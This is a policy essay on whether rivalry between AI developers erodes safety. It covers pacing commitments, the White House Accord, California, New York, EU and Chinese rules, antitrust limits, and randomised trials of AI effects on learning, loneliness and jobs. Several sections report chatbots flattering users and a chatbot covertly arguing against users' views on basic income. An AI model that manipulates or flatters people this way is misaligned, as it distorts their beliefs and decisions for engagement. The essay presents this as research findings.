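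*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because other research continues while the pretraining run waits. This does not contradict Amodei, because a company can lose six weeks to its rivals while the field loses almost no time. The company's loss matters more for the first step, where the question is whether a developer will accept falling behind rivals in order to be careful.

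Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

| Waiting period, kept up throughout AI's takeoff | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
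|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, which he stresses are very uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the promise almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of models will follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

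The delay and the wait would do little about fraud or bad medical advice from models that are already on sale. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a more relevant measure: the company has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public so that safety and security measures can keep up. If the pause lasts and its rivals keep releasing models, Anthropic will probably lose customers, so the pause would be a better test of its willingness to bear a cost.

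### Rivalry that raises standards

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that competition can also make developers more careful, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this theory, but the mechanism is sensible because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety.

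A recent example fits the theory. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar scheme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic. It may also have been responding to the White House Accord, which called for similar steps across the industry, and in that case a shared standard deserves the credit.

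OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. That is a lot of computing power that OpenAI could have used to serve customers or train models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards. A developer that wanted to save money could have looked for reasons to conclude otherwise.

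### What would show that rivalry was the cause

According to the published record, AI developers have shortened tests and weakened promises, but they have also taken some expensive precautions. To find out how much of this is due to rivalry, researchers would need to know how much testing a company planned for each model and how much it did. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans 30 days of testing for every model. It tests for an average of 18 days when a rival launches a competing product during that period, and 28 days otherwise. If all the models date from the same year, better tools and more experience cannot easily explain the difference.

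Such a comparison could still miss the effect. Chilean inspection firms became lenient at least six months before a competitor opened, and an AI company that always expects a rival launch might shorten every test. Internal messages would help, especially if managers gave their reasons when they moved a release date.

Counting the serious faults found after release would help test OpenAI's explanation that automation makes up for the lost time. If it does, models tested for a week should have no more of these faults than similar models tested for months. Researchers would have to adjust for the number of users, because faults are more likely to be found in a widely used model.

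Some of this evidence may become public. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, its policy requires it to explain how that argument affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Embedded evaluators could check the explanation against what employees tell them. They could also compare planned and actual testing times, if companies let them see the schedules and publish their findings.

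## What existing safety rules cover and leave out

A developer's weakened promises matter less if a law or firm agreement still holds it and its rivals to a minimum standard. The argument about haste depends on there being no such minimum, which is only partly true. By December 2026 the European Union, China, California and New York had adopted rules on AI, and six American companies had signed an accord at the White House. But the rules for the most powerful models mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the rules for smaller harms are scattered across other laws.

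### The White House Accord and its relatives

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text, much of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
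- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Only the first layer names any harms. It mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into other systems. A company could add fraud or emotional dependence to its list, but the accord does not call for this.

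The voluntary White House AI safety accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies already followed several of its practices. In early December they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. However, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses the deadlines, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

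The accord is a weak shared standard because each company sets its own minimum and hires its own auditor. Roughly the same arrangement led garages in New York and Chile to pass polluting cars. The accord also does not limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside it. Still, a director who has received an auditor's warning can't easily claim ignorance later, which may matter more in court than the promise itself.

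Other agreements from 2026 have similar weaknesses. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had kept the resulting framework private. Smaller developers cannot read the framework, which makes it hard for them to follow.

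Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. They promised a common framework for testing frontier models, with a particular focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In early December, several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles after talks that King Charles III had started. These principles are much broader than the declaration, covering the environment, fairness and human dignity, but LaCasse considers it unclear whether they bind anyone.

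In 2024, leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, pledging to develop tools for detecting fakes and to assess their models for risks to elections. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the pledge expired at the end of that year and that the conference where they had signed it made no effort to replace it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.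 The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

California's SB 53 requires every large developer to have a safety framework and follow it, but each developer chooses how careful its framework is. The law doesn't set a minimum amount of testing, and a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from dropping a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

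The law requires developers to report only single incidents of a few listed kinds. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to a thousand people in separate conversations and several of them died, its developer would probably have nothing to report.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same kinds of danger but is stricter, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing such state laws into federal law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), but Congress has not yet passed a comparable statute.

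### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a standard that all competitors share. It covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

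For a developer with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be €1.5 billion. In the earlier hypothetical example, an extra month of testing cost a developer about $60 million in sales. Neither law requires that extra month. If they did, a California penalty of $1 million would hardly affect a developer's decision about whether to skip it, but the European fine easily could.

A Code of Practice gives more detail on the EU AI Act's general duties. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate compliance. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Code's commitments include sending the EU's AI Office a safety report before a model goes on the market. Signatories must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using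 criteria they set themselves.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The inclusion of harmful manipulation sets the Code apart from the American texts. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being among the types they should consider. The Code's own examples include mental health, the environment and the concentration of power.

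The Code covers most of the harms at issue on paper, but much depends on which risks a developer classifies as systemic and whether the AI Office challenges that classification. Under the Act, a systemic risk must also stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models, so loneliness caused by a companion app that runs on a small, cheap model would probably not qualify.

Separate rules for "high-risk" uses deal more directly with discrimination. They cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a university place or a loan, and they require good training data and human oversight. The EU has postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices, Leaseurope gives a date of 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that made the change, attributes the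 delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Job applicants will therefore get these protections more than three years after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Delays like this one are expected under the speed route, although the delay alone does not show that anyone has suffered from it.

The same law weakened companies' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to "take measures to support" that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level.

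The Omnibus did, however, tighten the rules on sexual deepfakes. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the date new bans took effect. The bans prohibit selling systems meant to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. They also prohibit selling systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. According to the European Parliament and Council, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce it.

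This is fully a shared safety standard, and it covers a harm far below any catastrophic threshold. It also lets competition improve safety. When one developer builds a better filter, the state of the art rises and the others may have to catch up, whereas the competitor clause in OpenAI's framework can make a rival's carelessness a reason for OpenAI to relax its own safeguards.

### Labels and companion chatbots

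China focuses more on what ordinary users see. Since September 2025, its labelling rules have required AI services to put a visible label on realistic synthetic text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers. Users can ask for content without the visible label if they accept responsibility for it, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months. Regulators punish breaches under existing laws. A determined fraudster can remove both labels or use a foreign model, so the system works best against careless sharing.

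The EU has comparable transparency duties, which apply from 2 August 2026 according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The accompanying code on how to mark AI content is voluntary.

In 2026 China also adopted rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality. The Cyberspace Administration of China had published a draft in December 2025 that would have made services interrupt users with a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It banned services designed to replace human contact or make people addicted, and it required a person to take over a conversation when a user spoke of suicide. Regulators could suspend a service that refused to comply. Protecting lonely users was not the draft's only purpose, since it also banned spreading rumours and harming the national honour.

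California has a narrower law, SB 243, in force since January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must remind users they know are children to take a break every three hours, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law shows that legislators can write rules for these products before anyone settles how much harm they do. It is less clear whether the rules help, since users can easily dismiss a reminder.

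### Harms and rules compared

In the table, "if identified" means that a developer must deal with the harm only if its own assessment finds a systemic risk.

| Harm | White House Accord | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code for advanced models | Other AI rules described above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Named | Named, at catastrophic scale | Always assessed | Few |
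| False information and manipulation | Not named | Not named | Manipulation always assessed | Labels in the EU and China |
| Fraud | Not named | Only theft or extortion by an unsupervised AI, at catastrophic scale | If identified | Labels |
| Mental health and dependence | Not named | Not named | If identified | Chatbot rules in China and California |
| Discrimination and privacy | Not named | Not named | If identified | EU high-risk rules from December 2027, ban on sexual deepfakes |
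| Skills and autonomy | Not named | Not named | If identified | Weak EU duty to support staff training |
| Jobs and inequality | Not named | Not named | If identified | Rules on fair hiring, none on job losses |
| Market and political power | Not named | Not named | If identified | None |
| Energy and environment | Not named | Not named | If identified | EU duty to document a model's energy use |

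The American rules for frontier developers focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European rules start with the same risks but allow for others.

Politics explains part of the pattern, because politicians who disagree about bias, misinformation, diversity and climate change can still agree that a chatbot should not help anyone make nerve gas. Kraus describes how Britain's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in 2025 and dropped bias from its work, and how the Trump administration proposed removing the other three topics from a US government guide to AI risk.

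Safety rules also leave out some harms because developers cannot test for them before release. A developer can check whether a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, but it cannot predict from a laboratory test how the model will affect translators' wages. Retraining, taxes and unemployment insurance suit that problem better than a rule about models, so not all the empty cells in the jobs row are oversights.

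### Law that already applies

Opponents of new AI rules often argue that existing law already prohibits most of these harms or makes companies pay for them. Fraud is a crime whatever tool the criminal uses. An employer whose biased software rejects older applicants can face an age discrimination claim. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive products. American employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers pay for injuries from defective products, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proof of carelessness.

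This is a strong reply because general law binds every competitor, has no computing threshold, and is applied by courts to harm that has happened instead of to a forecast. It is also ready, unlike the EU's technical standards.

The weakness of liability law is that it usually works after the damage and one case at a time. If a tenth of the people a chatbot hurts go to court and half of them win full compensation, the developer pays for 5% of the harm. In the earlier example, a firm without rivals cut its tests unless it expected to pay for about 22%. Punitive damages could close the gap, but only if they raised the average award to about four and a half times the harm. Class actions help when many people have the same small loss and can prove its cause. The chatbot suits now before US courts were filed after the alleged injuries, and judges have yet to decide what the developers owed their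 users.

Existing law also leaves some harms uncovered. The new European directive does not cover discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial losses. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive to make other claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025, according to Kraus. The notice period for layoffs is short compared with the nine or ten months that retraining takes in Levy Yeyati's model, even when there is no queue for it. A translator whose employer switches to a safe, accurate program has usually suffered no legal wrong.

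Judges can require a higher standard of care than is customary in an industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. An AI developer could likewise be held liable for inadequate testing even if its rivals had tested just as little. But such a ruling comes years after the developer skips the tests, when the model is long out of date.

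### Why developers cannot simply agree

If governments are slow, the developers might write a common standard themselves. The White House Accord already commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety practices, but antitrust law limits what they can decide there. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise by all the leading companies to release models more slowly looks a lot like a cartel's promise to restrict output.

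On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

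A 1978 US Supreme Court ruling makes such an agreement harder to defend by pointing to the dangers of competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The argument about AI starts from nearly the same claim. The Court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts are more lenient towards common technical standards, weighing their benefits against any damage to competition. Developers are therefore probably at less legal risk if they agree on how to test a model than on when to release it, but the models of rivalry suggest that an agreement on speed would matter most.

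Competitors could abuse a general exemption from competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. AI developers allowed to coordinate on safety could likewise agree to do no more than they have to.

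Regulators could take a more limited step than an exemption by issuing guidance that lists the topics companies may safely discuss, such as test methods and security incidents. The Federal Trade Commission is well placed to help write this guidance because it enforces antitrust law and, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its chairman helps lead the White House's AI task force. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers. A statute would protect developers more firmly, because a company does not need its rivals' consent to obey a safety law.

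## Controlled experiments on what AI does to people

A law that makes every developer take more care is worthwhile only if the extra care prevents harm. Randomised experiments can test this second step of the argument better than most other evidence. Researchers randomly assign people to different AI systems, or to none, so the groups should differ in little else. Few of these experiments compare the same system with and without a safeguard. Most test the more basic question of whether AI changes what people believe, know or feel, because if it doesn't, there is no such harm for a safeguard to prevent.

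### Persuasion in paid chats and in ordinary use

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them. Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after it. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

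| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, they practised against it for the coached round and lost again.

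The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, seem to have won by writing more, and faster. They replied within a second and averaged 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by about 4 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Such a limit could serve as a safeguard, but it would make a chatbot tedious to use for almost every other purpose.

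Making the models more accurate might not make them less persuasive. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and true and false claims were about equally effective. Greater accuracy would still leave people with fewer false beliefs.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave 21p more after talking to the AI and 7p more after talking to a fundraiser. But most of the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months.

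Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a situation closer to a company secretly biasing its own product. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

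Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the first would take an average person from the 50th percentile to the 51st and the second to the 64th. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with covert argument and by 21 with the open conversation. The margin of error on the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so covert argument may have had no effect on that question.

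Across the studies, AI is very persuasive when someone is in a conversation meant to persuade them, but people rarely have such conversations in ordinary use. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject.

Rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it because of the experiment, which is a fifth of 0.36. The covert arguments were also much weaker: the sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

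Timing probably matters too. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Since most of the persuasion in the British experiments faded, a fairer comparison would measure both effects after the same delay.

A determined company might build a more persuasive chatbot than this one, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. But the study's conditions already favored persuasion. The researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and added economic news to the app when too few users were hearing the arguments. The effect could well be smaller in a heated election.

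Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Competition therefore gives developers some reason not to manipulate users this way.

### A tutor with and without safeguards

The clearest test of whether a safeguard changes a harm is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics in class with one of two GPT-4 chatbots, or with none, and then took an exam without AI. GPT Base worked like an ordinary ChatGPT window. GPT Tutor had extra instructions to protect learning by giving hints instead of full answers and drawing on teachers' advice about the problems.

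| Chatbot used in practice | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Little or no loss |

This trial shows that part of the loss of skill belongs to the second step rather than the speed route, even though the chatbot does exactly what the student asks. Both groups used the same model, so the difference in exam grades must come from the chatbot's design. The safeguard was just a better set of instructions that combined hints with teachers' advice, and the trial does not show which of them helped. The safeguard prevented a harm, but GPT Tutor's large advantage during practice produced no comparable gain in the exam.

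The sessions covered only about 15% of the curriculum, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. A smaller trial also suggests that a carefully designed tutor does little harm. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo and colleagues (2025) replaced ordinary English homework with interactive GPT-4 sessions for some students in four high-school classes. These students learned no less than the others, and one group learned significantly more. But no students used a plain chatbot, so the trial is weaker evidence that the tutor's design made the difference.

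It is less clear that competing developers would choose the safer design. The students in the mathematics trial used whichever tool the researchers assigned. At home, a tired student choosing between a chatbot that gives hints and one that gives answers will often want the answers. A developer that offered only hints would lose that student to a rival, although it might win contracts with schools.

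### Quick answers and adult skills

Newer experiments find similar losses among adults after much shorter use. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what AI writes.

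*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading, each lasting about 15 minutes. Some participants had help from GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI then solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone.

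That gap of 17 percentage points is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but the AI could solve them for weak participants. This rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before AI was available, and the gap shrank to 6 points, with scores of 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for those who had not. People who had used AI also skipped slightly more problems, but in this experiment the difference was not significant. The evidence that AI use reduces ability is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

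The assistant in the fraction experiments had the correct solutions in its instructions, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the loss. How people used it may matter more. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access. Since they hadn't used it, they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Such differences may also help explain why, among the programmers, the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz and the four who delegated all the coding averaged 39%.

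A better test would randomly assign people to different ways of using AI, as the mathematics trial did. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving users feedback about their own thinking makes them delegate less of it to an assistant. If this feedback also improved their later unaided work, developers would have another cheap safeguard.

### Chatbots as company

The evidence on loneliness is less alarming. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people used a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

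However, every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one. Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use it more had worse outcomes, but this may be because heavy use makes people lonely or because lonely people use chatbots more.

Experiments that compare chatbots with other activities mostly find short-term benefits. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, a wellness chatbot improved students' well-being over six weeks. Daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, but the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

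An AI companion that helps for six weeks could still do harm over two years if it slowly replaced friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. This is a prediction from patterns of use, and it does not show whether the companionship or the lower well-being came first.

Trials of this size are also too small to reliably detect rare, severe harms. Suppose a chatbot drove one user in 10,000 into a severe crisis, which would be 10,000 people among 100 million users. A trial with 981 people would have about a 9% chance of including at least one such person, and a single case would barely change the averages.

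### Flattery that users prefer

Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter their users, is a harm that competition could plausibly make worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

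They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it.

| Measure after the live chat | Flattering chatbot, compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher |
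| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | 13% higher |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Their willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. The smaller effect in the live chat is probably a better guide to ordinary use, because people know more about their own quarrels and have firmer views of them.

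These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. But developers have to choose how readily a chatbot agrees, and this choice changed what people intended to do.

Covert political argument put users off, but they trusted flattering chatbots more and wanted to use them again. A developer that made its chatbot more critical might therefore lose customers even if the chatbot gave better advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem. However, they measured what people said they would do, and an experiment that let users switch between real products would be more convincing.

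Labelling replies as AI-generated would probably not help much. In the experiment, people who were told that a reply came from AI trusted it less than people who were told it came from a human, but its flattery affected them just as strongly. The labelling rules in China and the EU may help people recognise fakes without protecting them from bad advice.

### Old models and short trials

AI companies have since replaced the models used in most of these trials. The mathematics trial used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and the programming and companionship trials used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The 49% figure for flattery may already be out of date, because developers can change how much a model flatters with each release. People's reactions to flattery probably change more slowly.

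*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combines many studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, but the versions it compares in its discussion are ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Newer coding agents are a bigger change because they can write whole programs with little human input. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to reduce learning even more than chatbots do, because composing a question for a chatbot at least requires some thought.

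The trials are also far too short to show effects over years. Each quarter-hour of AI help clearly doesn't permanently remove 6 percentage points of someone's ability to solve fractions, because a person who started at 77% would then have none left after 13 sessions. People may recover within a day, the loss may level off, or it may build up slowly in people who never practise alone. A test taken minutes after people lose access to the AI cannot show which of these happens.

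Effects on institutions are harder still to test, because a trial usually changes what some individuals do but leaves the rules around them unchanged. In the mathematics trial, GPT Base raised practice grades but lowered exam grades. If a whole country's students used it for coursework, coursework grades would become a worse measure of who understands mathematics. Universities might then rely more on exams, which could limit the damage, or they might not notice the problem for years.

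### Adding up individual effects

An accurate estimate of the effect on individuals does not give the effect on a society. Political persuasion, for example, can cancel out. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot argued against both supporters and opponents of basic income, so the 1-point shift was away from each person's own view and not a change in national opinion. Two campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots might likewise leave an election result almost unchanged.

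If only one side has such a chatbot, or the company behind a popular one favours a side, the effects add up. A 1-point shift would turn a 49.6% vote into a narrow majority. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when both sides have equal access, the companies that build the models can influence the contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

Flattery can do more damage to a pair of people than to either of them alone. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice and 50% did after flattery. If both people in a quarrel consult the same kind of chatbot and decide independently, the chance that neither apologises is 6% with critical chatbots and 25% with flattering ones. If one apology is enough to end most quarrels, a trial in which only one person gets chatbot advice will underestimate the harm.

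Lost skills may matter little while only a few people lose them, since others can do the work or catch the mistakes. A programmer who cannot find errors in AI-written code can ask a colleague, but if all the company's programmers learned the same way, it may have nobody who can find them. The company may have little need for the skill, though, if AI becomes reliable enough to check its own code.

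Researchers could learn more by randomising whole schools or workplaces, so that teachers and managers also have time to adapt. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing instruments are good enough to measure what people can do without AI. Finding people who will go without it may be harder. In two of the pilot studies for the programming trial, 35% and then about 25% of participants used AI after being told not to. Those sessions lasted about an hour, whereas a school trial would have to keep its groups apart for years.

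## Measurements of AI's effects on jobs, information, crime and resources

Researchers can use records of everyday life to follow millions of people for years, which no trial has done. But the people in these records were not randomly assigned to be affected by AI, so researchers must find another basis for comparison. Studies of young workers in the same country and years have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they made different comparisons.

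### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at ADP's client firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", a rating of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. Software development is highly exposed, unlike construction.

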